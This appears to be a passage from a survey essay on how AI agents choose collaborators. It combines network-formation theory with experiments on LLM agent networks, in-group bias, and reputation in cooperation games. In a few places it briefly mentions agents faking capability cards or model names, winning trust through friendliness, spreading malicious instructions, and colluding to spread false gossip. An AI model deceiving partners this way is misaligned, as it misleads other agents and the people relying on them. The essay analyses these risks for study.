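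The sum stays finite if d is below 1/(limit − 1), where the limit is the number of partners an agent has room for. Bjerre-Nielsen proves that, under this condition, the share of links between agents of the same type approaches 100% as the population grows, and sorting causes no loss. The condition is harder to meet when the limit is higher. With a limit of three, d must be below 0.5, and with a limit of twenty, it must be below about 0.053.

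This result uses a much more demanding idea of stability, in which groups of any size can coordinate their moves. A network that is stable in this sense must be efficient, because otherwise all the agents together could switch to a better one. The theorem therefore shows that the best very large network is almost completely sorted, but not that agents choosing partners two at a time will reach it.

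The effect of population size depends on how quickly value fades. If it hardly fades, agents in large clusters gain a lot from bridges and will eventually build them. If it fades quickly, they lose little by staying apart. The waste is most likely to last when value fades at a moderate rate, or when the groups are too small for a bridge to be worthwhile for the two agents who would build it.

### When agents are merely stuck

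Agents can also stay segregated because nobody wants to move first, even though everyone would be content once all the others had moved. De Martí and Zenou (2013) model this possibility in *Segregation in Friendship Networks*, with groups such as black and white students in American schools in mind. People in such groups may find it easier to befriend members of another group once they already know some.

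Their model keeps Jackson and Wolinsky's benefits, which fade with distance in the network, but adds a cost to links between groups. The extra cost is C × s × t, where s and t are the shares of the two members' other links that go to their own groups. If all their other links go to their own groups, the extra cost is C. If half of each member's other links go to the other group, it is a quarter of C.

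Suppose there are two groups of three. A direct partner is worth 0.3, an agent two steps away 0.09, every link subtracts 0.02 from the payoff of each agent it joins, and C is 0.6. When the groups are completely separate, each agent gets 0.56. A first link between the groups would add 0.48 to the payoff of each agent it joins but subtract 0.62, so nobody forms one. But if all six agents are linked to each other, each mixed link subtracts only 0.17, and each agent gets 0.95. Nobody wants to leave that network either. An agent that cut one mixed link would lose 0.14, partly because its other mixed links would then subtract more.

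Both networks are therefore pairwise stable, and everyone prefers the integrated one. The ring of six agents, by contrast, breaks up because some of its members can do better. Bjerre-Nielsen describes the first problem as a lack of coordination and the second as misaligned incentives. A temporary push towards integration could have a permanent effect in de Martí and Zenou's model, whereas in Bjerre-Nielsen's the agents would go back to their own kind as soon as the push ended.

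In de Martí and Zenou's model, segregation produces more total value than integration when the extra cost of mixed links is high enough. Agents can still get stuck in an integrated network under these conditions, because each finds it worthwhile to keep its mixed links as long as everyone else does.

AI agents might need extra work to collaborate across clusters if each cluster has developed its own formats and working habits. An agent that has adapted to one outsider may need less work to adapt to the next. A shared protocol such as A2A should reduce the initial work, though it won't remove differences in how agents divide tasks or report problems.

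So far, the agents have considered only their immediate gains. Song and van der Schaar (2015), in *Dynamic Network Formation with Foresighted Agents*, let them plan ahead. In each round, two randomly chosen agents can form a link if both agree, and any agent can cut links at any time. All agents follow a shared plan to build an agreed network. If anyone departs from the plan, everyone cuts all their links for a set number of rounds before starting again. Song and van der Schaar prove that any network that gives every agent a positive payoff can last under such a plan, as long as the agents are patient enough and a public signal reveals any departure.

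The ring of six would qualify, because even its worst-off member gets 3.35. But the two triangles also qualify, so patience makes the better network possible but doesn't make it likely. The punishment also seems hard to apply to AI agents that work for different firms. Each firm would have to stop its agents from working with anyone because two agents had changed partners, and the agents would need to know about links they weren't part of.

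### Which AI agents fit the model

Wasteful sorting depends on agents having limited room for partners. Bjerre-Nielsen shows that if each agent could work with everyone, all would link to all, and this network would be both stable and efficient. Agents can also avoid separating when the limit is fairly generous. Suppose there are fifteen strong agents and fifteen weak ones, each with room for twenty partners. Each agent can link to the fourteen others of its own type and still have six slots for the other type. Bjerre-Nielsen proves that such a network is also stable and efficient.

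Sorting depends on how many partners each agent can take on compared with how many similar agents there are. Because software is easily copied, copying could weaken or strengthen sorting. A strong agent that uses copies to serve more partners may have room for weak ones, but if the copies act as separate agents, there are more strong agents to partner with each other.

Links between AI agents can also carry very little work. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, notes that much of the research treats a link as either present or absent. But an agent could send 1% of its jobs to a partner in another cluster and keep the rest of its time for its usual partners. If that were enough to get most of the benefit of an indirect connection, a bridge would take up far less than a whole slot for each member, and they would be more willing to build it.

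Types are also less fixed than in the model. A developer can move a weak agent to a better language model, which has a large effect on sorting. When a link's value is the product of the two capabilities a and b, K equals (a − b)²/(2ab). Raising the weak agents in the six-agent example from capability 1 to 2 cuts K from 0.67 to 0.08. Sorting then breaks down once indirect connections are worth more than 2.7% of direct ones. But if the strong agents improve to 9 and the weak ones stay at 1, K rises to 3.6, and sorting is efficient until indirect connections are worth 44% of direct ones. A wider capability gap therefore makes separation more durable, but also makes it efficient over a larger range of values for indirect connections.

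The model assumes that all agents know each other's types, which is a poor description of agents that choose partners from self-written cards and ratings that are easy to fake. A strong agent that can't recognise weak agents may partner with a few by accident, and some of those links could be useful bridges. Better information about capability would help agents find good partners, but it might also lead them to drop these bridges. Even with perfect information, the margin can be small. In the six-agent example, the first pair stands to lose only 0.7 of 20 units, or 3.5%. The language models in Guo and colleagues' experiment on team formation could misjudge payoffs by much more than that.

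Song and van der Schaar extend their result to agents that don't know each other's types at first. Under some further assumptions, patient agents can learn the types by forming links, and the better network can still last. These agents typically need more patience than agents that know all the types from the start.

The least certain premise is that AI agents benefit from their partners' partners at all. They might, if partners pass on what they learn elsewhere. For example, a coding agent that works with a security specialist could bring that specialist's corrections into its next project with a different partner. But an agent that works for several clients may have to keep each one's information confidential. Many links between agents also last only one task, which leaves little time for anything to spread.

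Where information does travel, it probably loses value along the way, as the news articles did in Hammond and colleagues' rewriting experiment. If so, an agent many steps away is worth less than one nearby, which favours the version of the theory in which value fades with distance. In that version, sorting causes a smaller loss in large populations.

Spillovers can also be harmful, as when faulty code or malicious instructions spread through the same links. Two agents may then form a bridge that benefits them but leaves the network as a whole worse off. Jackson and Wolinsky show a similar problem in a model of researchers who write papers together. Each new project leaves a researcher less time for existing co-authors, who have no say in the matter, so stable networks tend to have too many links rather than too few.

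## What language-model agents do when they choose

The theory so far assumes that agents know how capable each possible partner is, choose the partners that benefit them most, and have room for only a few. In experiments, language-model agents tend to favour stronger partners, but an assigned role or a meaningless group label can also influence their choices. Most of these experiments also let an agent have as many partners as it likes. Strong agents then tend to become hubs that many others consult, rather than form their own cluster.

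### Stronger models usually become central

Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, grew networks of agents over 100 steps. Each network contained two types of agent, which differed in their underlying model, their role, or both. It began with two agents of each type and no links. In about half the steps, a program called the administrator added an agent and put it in touch with existing ones. In the other steps, it arranged contacts among existing agents. A network would therefore end up with about 54 agents.

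In each contact, the sender wrote a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it. The receiver could refuse, or accept and decide how much text, how many extra rounds of discussion and how much reasoning to devote to the sender. The receiver's prompt included the sender's role and model name, and an instruction to favour agents that seemed reliable, judging by how persuasive, representative and confident their pitches were.

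In one task, the agents answered questions about passages from old books, and in the other, they debated questions such as whether language-learning apps can make someone fluent. Zhang and Krishnamurthy split the information for each question into five pieces and gave each agent only one, so agents had to consult others to answer well.

They measured a type's influence by dividing the communication its agents sent by the communication they received. Because the receiver decides how much to accept, a type has high influence when other agents listen to it more than it listens to them. Suppose that, out of 100 units of communication, 30 pass between strong agents, 30 between weak agents, 30 from strong to weak and 10 from weak to strong. The strong agents send 60 units and receive 40, so their influence is 1.5. The weak agents send 40 and receive 60, so theirs is 0.67.

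Stronger models usually had more influence and held more of the central positions. This was true of Gemini-3.5-Flash against Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 against GPT-4.1-mini, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Across companies, GPT agents generally had more influence than Llama agents, Gemini more than Qwen, and Grok more than Mistral. The gap varied with the task and the pair of models.

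Part of this hierarchy came from the experiment's design. When the administrator needed an existing agent, it first picked a type, more likely the one that had already communicated more, and then picked an agent of that type at random. For example, if the two types had equal numbers of agents but one had sent 60% of all communication by step 50, its agents would get about 58% of the next chances to make a pitch. Zhang and Krishnamurthy defend this rule as realistic because no agent can look at every other agent in a large network. A registry that listed popular agents first would work similarly.

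Such a rule can turn an early lead into a lasting one even if receivers have no preference. But it doesn't explain why the stronger model usually gets the lead. Both types start equal, so without any preference each should come out ahead about half the time. Which model gets ahead therefore seems to depend on the agents, while the size of the gap depends partly on the rule.

It is less clear what the receivers were responding to. A strong model may have contributed more useful information, written a more persuasive pitch, or had a name that the receiver associated with quality. In a real marketplace, an agent could write a misleading pitch or give a false model name.

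Zhang and Krishnamurthy also prove that, under certain assumptions, each type's share of communication settles at a stable level. They trained a simple model on the agents' individual decisions, and it predicted how these shares would develop with an average error of about 10% for the GPT pair and 11% for the Gemini pair. The hierarchy can therefore be predicted fairly well from how agents of each type respond to each other in single contacts.

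### When a role matters more than ability

The results changed when Zhang and Krishnamurthy gave the two types different roles. In the question-answering task, they compared explainers with verifiers, and analysts told to be comprehensive with analysts told to be selective. In the debate, they compared proponents with opponents. When every agent ran on the same model, either Gemini-3.5-Flash or a GPT model, the explainers, comprehensive analysts and proponents generally had more influence than their counterparts.

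The researchers then gave the less influential roles a stronger model. For example, verifiers ran on a stronger Gemini model than explainers. The stronger agents still typically had less influence, which Zhang and Krishnamurthy call a "glass-ceiling effect".

This comparison may exaggerate the problem, because the roles call for different amounts of sending and receiving. An explainer supplies material, whereas a verifier needs material to check. A verifier could therefore have low influence just by doing its job, even if other agents take its corrections seriously.

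In a further test, the researchers froze finished networks and had the agents exchange messages for five rounds to see what happened to false claims, averaging the results over 50 questions. When the more reliable agents were central, the share of agents with correct answers rose and the share making false claims fell. The opposite happened when less reliable agents were central. False claims that started with central agents reached more of the network, while those that started at the edge often stayed there.

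This test shows that putting unreliable agents in central positions is dangerous. But all the agents ran on Gemini-3.5-Flash, so it doesn't show that weaker models in those positions spread more false claims.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also reduced how much agents in the influential role could communicate to the others. This modestly improved the answers when the influential agents were less reliable than the others and worsened the answers when they were more reliable, so whether a hierarchy is harmful depends on how reliable its influential agents are.

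### Hubs are not clusters

A network in which weak agents all link to a strong hub isn't sorted. Zhang and Krishnamurthy's influence score doesn't measure how sorted a network is, because anything one strong agent sends to another adds equally to what strong agents send and what they receive. In a completely segregated network, each type would send exactly as much as it received, so both types would have an influence of 1. Their influence can differ only if information passes between the types, as 40 of the 100 units do in the example. The finding that strong models have more influence is therefore evidence against complete segregation in these networks.

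Other experiments have produced hubs too. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, grew networks by adding one agent at a time. Each newcomer saw a random selection of existing members and chose which to link to. When it saw only how many links each member had, it mostly chose those with the most. Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, found the same tendency. It was stronger in GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 than in the older GPT-3.5, and it led to star-shaped networks, with most links going to very few agents. Newcomers may have taken popularity as a sign of quality, but link counts were also the only information they had.

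Hubs have also appeared outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, and well-connected agents interacted mostly with less connected ones. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) describes a dense core containing 0.9% of agents, surrounded by a large periphery with few links.

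Most contact on Moltbook went one way. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) studied 6,159 agents during the platform's first three and a half days. Only about a fifth of links were mutual, and 93.5% of comments received no reply. A popular agent doesn't have to answer its commenters, so they take up little of its capacity.

Hubs and clusters can also coexist. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found a dense core on Moltbook, but removing the general forum from the data revealed 99 separate communities among 804 agents. These communities formed around shared forums, so they probably reflect topics more than capability.

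### Limited room and the right to refuse

To form a cluster of their own, strong agents need both limited room for partners and the ability to turn others down. If two strong agents have room for one partner each but can't refuse anyone, weak agents may fill those places before the strong agents find each other.

The right to refuse makes little difference when an agent gives up nothing by accepting. In one version of their experiment, Papachristou and Yuan required the chosen agent to confirm each link, and it always did. The receivers in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiment could also refuse, but they describe no limit on how many partners an agent could accept, so a strong agent didn't have to give up one partner to take another, as it would in Bjerre-Nielsen's model.

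AI weakens both conditions for clustering, because strong models are easy to copy and a company may be willing to serve anyone who pays. An agent that only needs a quick answer can consult a strong model without becoming one of its few partners. In such cases we should expect hubs, with many agents consulting the same strong model.

But companies can bring back scarcity and refusal. A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can send in a given period, so the customer has to choose which jobs to give the strong model. With an access rule, such as serving only approved businesses, a company refuses some customers in advance. A price works more like the side payments in Becker's theory, because a weak agent can still get a strong partner if the job is worth enough to the agent's owner. But if strong agents also earn more, they may outbid weak ones for the most expensive partners.

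Copying also doesn't remove the work of coordinating a team. In the model by Guo and colleagues, that work can outweigh the benefit of combining different skills. Clusters are therefore more likely in long joint projects than in brief consultations, even if the same models do both.

### Choosing a partner for the task

Agents can select on traits other than capability. The personality experiment by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, recorded 375 choices. All the candidates were equally capable, but the hosts treated personality as a kind of skill.

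Hosts without an assigned personality picked the imaginative, open candidate for all 30 creative tasks. They picked the conscientious candidate in 97% of planning and problem-solving trials and in 90% of trials that involved combining information. For analytical tasks, they picked the conscientious candidate 60% of the time and a neurotic candidate, described as quick to notice risks, 37% of the time. They never picked the agreeable candidate in the 375 trials, although research on human teams links agreeableness to slightly better performance.

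Hosts with an assigned personality chose a partner with the same personality in 11.1% of trials. The rate would have been 16.7% if they had chosen at random and 20% if they had chosen like the hosts without a personality. Conscientious hosts account for nearly all the shortfall from 20%. They chose another conscientious agent in only 13 of 45 trials, compared with the roughly 31 expected if they had chosen like hosts without a personality. They often explained that an imaginative or vigilant partner would supply something they lacked.

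These hosts acted as if partners had different strengths, whereas the theory of sorting places every agent on a single scale from weak to strong. The hosts chose partners according to the job and what the hosts could already do themselves. Agents that choose this way could form teams of varied specialists. But those teams could still be sorted by overall ability if the best planner worked with the best critic.

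The result may depend on the wording of the descriptions, which gave each candidate one strength and one drawback. The candidates also couldn't refuse, and being chosen often didn't use up their time. In a real market with so few favourites, many hosts would have to settle for someone else.

### Choosing similar partners from a list

Agents behaved very differently when researchers asked them to join a social network. In the main part of their study, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave each new agent one attribute, such as an age group, religious practice or political orientation. The agent then saw how many links each of 50 existing members had and their value for that attribute, and chose three members to link to. The study covered more than a million choices by four models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout.

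With all four models, agents tended to link to others who shared their attribute. This tendency was strongest for political orientation, where liberals and conservatives formed clearly separate clusters, and weakest for gender and education. GPT-4o Mini agents separated almost completely on nearly every attribute, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents separated much less by gender than by politics. Even when newcomers could see which members were the most popular, they often linked to similar members instead.

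Papachristou and Yuan found that even a trivial shared attribute can draw agents together. They gave 50 agents a random hobby, location and favourite colour, and let each form up to five links. Agents sought out others with the same favourite colour about as strongly as those with the same hobby, while a shared lucky number mattered less.

The models' preference for similar partners depended on the setting, however. Papachristou and Yuan also described real people to the models, using data from college friendships on Facebook, phone calls in Andorra and communication within a company, and asked whom each person would link to. The models favoured similar people in the college and phone networks. In the company network, which recorded only whether someone was a manager or a subordinate, they favoured people of the other rank, and subordinates often linked to managers. Papachristou and Yuan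 attribute this to the better career prospects that a link to a manager offers.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's results for education hint at the same motive. Agents without a college degree chose degree holders more often than degree holders chose them. If agents wanted only similar partners, we would expect these links to be about equally common in both directions. The difference suggests that agents treated a degree partly as a mark of quality, and so looked for better partners as well as similar ones.

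Agents in both studies also tended to reinforce the existing structure. Papachristou and Yuan started some networks with two clusters and told each agent how many partners it shared with each candidate. Most new links formed within the existing clusters. This tendency could make bridges between clusters rarer, including those that would raise total value.

### Group labels that carry no information

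A meaningless label can divide agents. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) created groups of 20 agents and labelled half of each group Kappa and the other half Tilon. On each turn, one agent met a random partner and chose one of six actions, such as complimenting, cooperating with or criticising it. A program then adjusted the agents' trust scores, which ran from 0 to 1, and showed agents their own scores on later turns. Lee ran 500 turns for each of six model families, with 20 repetitions of every condition.

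Agents trusted both groups about equally when the prompt hid the partner's label. When it showed the label, agents in all six families came to trust their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100. They gave the other group fewer compliments or offers to cooperate and more neutral replies, but didn't criticise it more often. In one pair of consecutive turns, an agent running on Qwen3 met two partners it trusted equally. It only greeted the one from the other group, but complimented the one from its own.

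Lee measured clustering by linking any two agents whose average trust in each other was at least 0.6. The clustering index is 1 when all links join agents with the same label and −1 when none do. Showing the labels raised the index in all six model families, but it became positive in only two, Qwen3 (0.09) and Falcon (0.08).

Zero is a slightly strict threshold for clustering. Each agent has nine possible partners in its own group and ten in the other, so random choice would give an index of about −0.05. With hidden labels, the six families scored between −0.07 and −0.05. With visible labels, the four families that stayed below zero scored between −0.04 and −0.01, slightly above the chance level, so they may also have clustered weakly.

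Lee's agents never chose whom to meet, so the experiment shows how they treat partners and only suggests whom they would pick. The scoring rules also magnify small differences, since each compliment raises both agents' trust in each other and the scores appear in later prompts. All the models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

In another condition, Lee allowed each agent only two offers of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its own turns. Favouritism didn't increase significantly in any family, and for Qwen3 the trust gap fell from 0.100 to 0.062. But this condition limited only generous actions, and agents still met partners from both groups at random, so it didn't test what happens when agents have room for only a few partners.

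If agents did sort by a meaningless label, the effect on output would depend on the task. Suppose there are two groups, each with one strong and one weak agent, and agents work only within their own group. Output would be lower than if they sorted by capability in the earlier two-step chain, but higher in the checking job. Real labels, such as the name of the company that built an agent, may also carry some information about quality, which would make favouritism harder to distinguish from a sensible choice.

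### Ties that grow out of conversation

Agents on a real platform may also get to know each other by talking. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents different personas, a memory, and access to a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The agents had no task and could contact anyone or no one. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point and compared the first 65 hours of each run.

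In every run, agents first contacted many others and then dropped most of them. A few pairs kept talking for at least seven hours in a row, and after that they usually continued. Some pairs formed in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain.

Similar personalities did not predict which pairs of agents would last, and similar personas predicted this only weakly. The emotions and traits that the two agents expressed when they first met predicted it better. Alisch and colleagues scored these in each agent's communication using the model's internal activity. Pairs that expressed similar traits unusually strongly at first contact became lasting pairs at 1.3 times the average rate, while the least promising mismatched pairs did so at about 0.6 times the average rate.

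These effects are modest and may not be general. First contact didn't improve predictions once the researchers accounted for how much a pair talked. The pattern also appeared with two other sets of personas but not when the agents ran on Llama 4 Scout. Alisch and colleagues expect agents with a shared task to keep more partners, since they would have reasons to stay in touch with agents they don't match.

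### Why the findings differ

| Experiment | What the agents were doing | What they could see | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Krishnamurthy | Answering questions and debating | Model, role and a persuasive pitch | Usually stronger models, but some roles mattered more |
| Wang and colleagues | Choosing one partner for a task | Personality, with capability equal | A personality that suited the task |
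| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Joining a social network | One attribute and number of links | Similar agents |
| Papachristou and Yuan | Forming social and work ties | Attributes, links or shared partners | Similar agents, but managers in a company |
| Lee | Meeting random partners | Group label and trust scores | Their own group, in how they treated it |
| Alisch and colleagues | Talking freely, with no task | Conversation and their own memories | Some partners whose expression matched theirs |

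Alisch and colleagues suggest that agents choose by attributes when researchers give them a list of these, and by conversation when they can talk. This fits their results and those of the two studies of social networks. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also used a list and found that hosts avoided their own kind.

The purpose of the link probably matters too. A host with a report to write can ask which candidate would write it best. A newcomer to a social network has no such test, so a model in that role may follow the human writing it learned from, in which people often befriend others like themselves. The company network also fits this explanation, since rank matters for a career and a favourite colour doesn't. But the studies used different models, traits and prompts, so to test the explanation, researchers would have to give the same model the same list of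 candidates and change only the purpose.

If the explanation is right, agents that choose partners for paid work should mostly look for signs of usefulness. Similarity would matter more when candidates look equally useful or when the task is vague. Candidates could easily look equally useful on today's registries, which reveal little about past performance.

None of these experiments directly tests whether agents sort by capability when partners are scarce. Zhang and Krishnamurthy used strong and weak models but described no limit on links, and the other studies either kept capability equal or didn't examine it. A direct test could use the same pairs of models, allow each agent only two or three partners, let either side end a link, and reward agents for what they produce together. The theory predicts that as the limit on partners tightened, strong agents would drop their weak partners and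 the hubs would break up into clusters.

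## Choosing partners by trustworthiness

Losing partners can lead an agent to stop cheating, but it can't make a weak agent capable. Sorting by trustworthiness gives agents a reason to behave well, so it may be worth having even if it lowers output at first. But agents have to infer honesty from past conduct, and the records of that conduct may be wrong.

### What an honest partner is worth

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to cheat. Two agents each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 units, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Whatever its partner does, an agent gets more by defecting (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects), yet each gets less when both defect than when both cooperate.

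Every agent in this game, including defectors, does better with a cooperative partner. A cooperator gains 3 units by swapping a defecting partner for a cooperating one, and a defector gains 4. If both agents must agree to a link, cooperators will pick each other, and defectors will have to work together.

If agents can't change their behavior, this sorting can lower the total payoff. Suppose two agents always cooperate and two always defect. The sorted pairs make 6 and 2 units, or 8 in total, while two mixed pairs make 5 each, or 10 in total. Mixing does better here because a cooperator and a defector make 5 units together, more than the 3 + 1 they get when each works with its own kind. With other payoffs, sorting may lose nothing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a version in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector paired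 with a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0, so both arrangements total 6.

If side payments were possible, defectors could pay cooperators to partner with them. A defector could give a cooperator 3.5 of the 5 units a mixed pair makes and keep 1.5, which is more than it gets with another defector. But cooperators would have little reason to trust a defector's promise to pay later, so the defector would have to pay in advance.

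The argument for sorting therefore depends on how the agents behave, which can change. If both defectors started cooperating, the four agents would make 12 units however they paired up.

### How much sorting makes honesty pay

Suppose half of a large population cooperates. Let p be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and q the chance that a defector's partner does. A cooperator then earns 3p on average, and a defector earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. If agents meet at random, p and q are both one half, so cooperators earn 1.5 and defectors earn 3.

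Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, in *Positive and negative selective assortment* (2025), measure sorting by the difference a = p − q. Every mixed pair contains one cooperator and one defector, and the two groups are equally large, so the share of cooperators with a defecting partner must equal the share of defectors with a cooperating one. In symbols, 1 − p = q. It follows that p = (1 + a)/2 and q = (1 − a)/2, and cooperation earns more when

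3(1 + a)/2 > 1 + 2(1 − a), which means a > 3/7.

To earn as much as defectors, cooperators must therefore be about 43 percentage points more likely than defectors to meet a cooperator. At that level, 71% of cooperators and 29% of defectors have a cooperative partner, and both types earn about 2.14 units.

For any share x of cooperators, the same steps give a threshold of (1 + x)/(3 + x). It rises from one third when cooperators are rare to one half when nearly everyone cooperates, because a defector gains more from each extra cooperative partner than a cooperator does. Moderate sorting can therefore leave a population with a mix of cooperators and defectors. If sorting stays at a = 0.4 and agents copy whichever behavior earns more, cooperation stops spreading once a third of the population cooperates.

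Agents can sort strongly even when each has only a few partners to choose from. In one of Izquierdo and colleagues' models, each agent sees how a few candidates behave and picks one of its own type if it can. With two candidates and a population that is half cooperative, a cooperator fails to find another cooperator only when both candidates are defectors, which happens a quarter of the time. Cooperators therefore pair with a cooperator 75% of the time (p), while defectors do so 25% of the time (q). That 50-point gap is already enough for cooperators to do better than defectors.

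This model makes two assumptions that make sorting easier: every agent sees conduct accurately, and defectors seek out other defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors would rather have a cooperator as a partner, so in practice they would end up together only if cooperators refused them.

Agents that refuse a partner must also be able to go without one. If everyone has to pair up, a single defector among cooperators still gets a partner and earns 5 every time, so sorting alone can't remove the last few defectors.

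An agent that expects to keep working has a further reason to be honest. If it cheats a cooperator, it immediately gains 2 units. If others find out and it then has to work with defectors, it loses 2 units per round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. One such round cancels the gain, and a second leaves the agent 2 units worse off than if it had been honest.

### Learning whom to trust

An agent can't find out whether a candidate is honest just by asking it. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues report in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2026) that a developer also can't find out whom an agent trusts by asking the agent. They had pairs of agents running on the same model build trust, for example through three rounds of small talk. They then measured one agent's trust in the other with a questionnaire, an investment game and a test of how easily the other could persuade it.

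After small talk, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 expressed much more trust in their partners, while DeepSeek-V3 barely changed its answers. Every way of building trust also made the agents easier to persuade, even though the arguments were the same. But the correlation between the agents' expressed trust and the trust shown in their behaviour ranged from weak to strongly negative. These models are old, and small talk may influence newer ones less. Still, the experiment shows how a dishonest agent could win trust by being friendly, without any record of good conduct.

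Experience is a better guide, provided choosers can tell what kind of partner they dealt with. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people. In each round, two candidates answered a question from a person called the selector, who had 10 points. The selector could keep the points or give them to one candidate, who then received 30 points and decided how many to return. In most groups, half the candidates were people and half were bots running on GPT-4o.

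The bots were much better partners, returning 19.1 points on average in the first experiment, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates. They also wrote messages more than twice as long, which could have helped selectors tell them apart. But with no labels, selectors chose humans 45% of the time and bots 41% of the time. They mistakenly attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' stinginess to bots. Always picking the candidate who wrote more would have found the more profitable one about 76% of the time, but selectors chose that candidate only 63% of the time in the second half of the game.

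In the second experiment, some groups saw which candidates were bots. The label initially made selectors less likely to choose bots, which they picked 36% of the time in the first two rounds, compared with 53% for humans. In the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%, because the labels let them learn separately how bots and humans behaved.

A third experiment ran for 18 rounds instead of 10. Bots eventually overtook humans even without labels, but selectors who couldn't tell bots from humans increasingly kept their points rather than work with anyone. So hiding identity can leave honest agents with fewer partners as well as protect cheats.

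In the second experiment, human candidates competing with labelled bots returned less as the game went on, even though they were chosen less often. Returning less made up for what they lost by being chosen less. Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody in the game had a reputation of their own. A generous human would alone have given up earnings to improve the reputation of all humans, while the others shared the benefit.

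The same problem could arise if AI agents chose partners by their underlying model or the company that built it. Doing so would help them avoid bad groups, but it would give any one firm using that model little reason to make its own agent behave better. Exclusion can change conduct only if it applies to the individual agent or its owner.

### Individual reputations and the freedom to drop partners

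In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) present RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents have reputations and choose their links. After each encounter, an agent briefly describes its partner's reliability, scores it from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep the partner for future rounds. It also updates its view of its own reputation. If it judges an encounter particularly good or bad, it can tell a third agent, which assesses how credible the gossip is and may drop its own link to the agent being discussed.

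Ren and colleagues ran each experiment five times, with 20 agents using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The agents played three games. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In another, they decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor handed money to a trustee, the money doubled, and the trustee could split it as promised or break the promise.

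The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, along with what happened when the researchers removed parts of the system.

| What agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Nearly all the benefit came from reputation. Gossip without lasting reputations helped somewhat, though the results varied widely between runs. Adding gossip to reputation raised cooperation by only 2 to 4 points. With 20 agents playing many rounds, most could probably judge each other from experience, so gossip added little.

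Ren and colleagues also drew the networks from one run of each game. With reputations, cooperators formed dense clusters and cut off agents with poor scores. Without reputations, links in the prisoner's dilemma stayed sparse, agents in the energy game linked to almost anyone, and the investment network fragmented. This clustering by reputation is the clearest case so far of language-model agents sorting by a trait that matters for their work.

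The effect appeared with more than one model. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation and gossip raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This result may have depended on the agents' instructions, however. Prompts told half the agents to be altruistic and half to be self-interested. If all 20 agents played equally often, the self-interested half must have cooperated at least 86% of the time to bring the average cooperation rate to 93%, so their conduct changed a great deal. But the altruists gave them partners worth keeping. Ren and colleagues also never tested reputations with random partners, so we can't tell how much of the change came from losing links and how much from agents thinking about their reputations.

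Being able to drop partners seems to help people cooperate. Ren and colleagues cite human experiments in which players could change their links, including *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* by Wang, Suri and Watts (2012). In these experiments, dropping partners helped cooperators find each other.

### Gossip among selfish agents

In a large market, an agent may never meet the same partner twice. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether gossip could keep agents cooperating under these conditions when none of them were altruists. In their main game, one agent can give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount b. The two never meet again, and in the next round the first agent needs help from someone else.

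A selfish agent has a reason to help only if other agents will learn whether it did. If agents refuse to help anyone with a record of refusing others, an agent that helps gives up c now and gains b in the next round. If one unit next round is worth γ units now, helping is worthwhile when γb ≥ c. This incentive exists only if the game has no known end. Nobody has a reason to help in a known last round, so nobody has a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

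Zhu and colleagues told agents running on eight models to maximise their own long-run gains. Without gossip, agents on six models never helped, while GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. The researchers then let each recipient gossip by broadcasting a message about the helper in one of five tones, so the recipient could judge the helper as well as report what it did. Agents then helped between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode reached 100%.

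The reasoning models mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, and they generally helped more when the future counted for more. They seem to have responded to incentives rather than just being friendly, and the argument for sorting depends on that. But agents in this study were paired by chance and couldn't choose their partners. They punished cheats by withholding help when they met them.

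Zhu and colleagues also tested whether agents could abuse gossip. They added two agents that never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. Cooperation fell sharply when, instead of gossiping, agents could broadcast only a 0 or a 1 with no agreed meaning.

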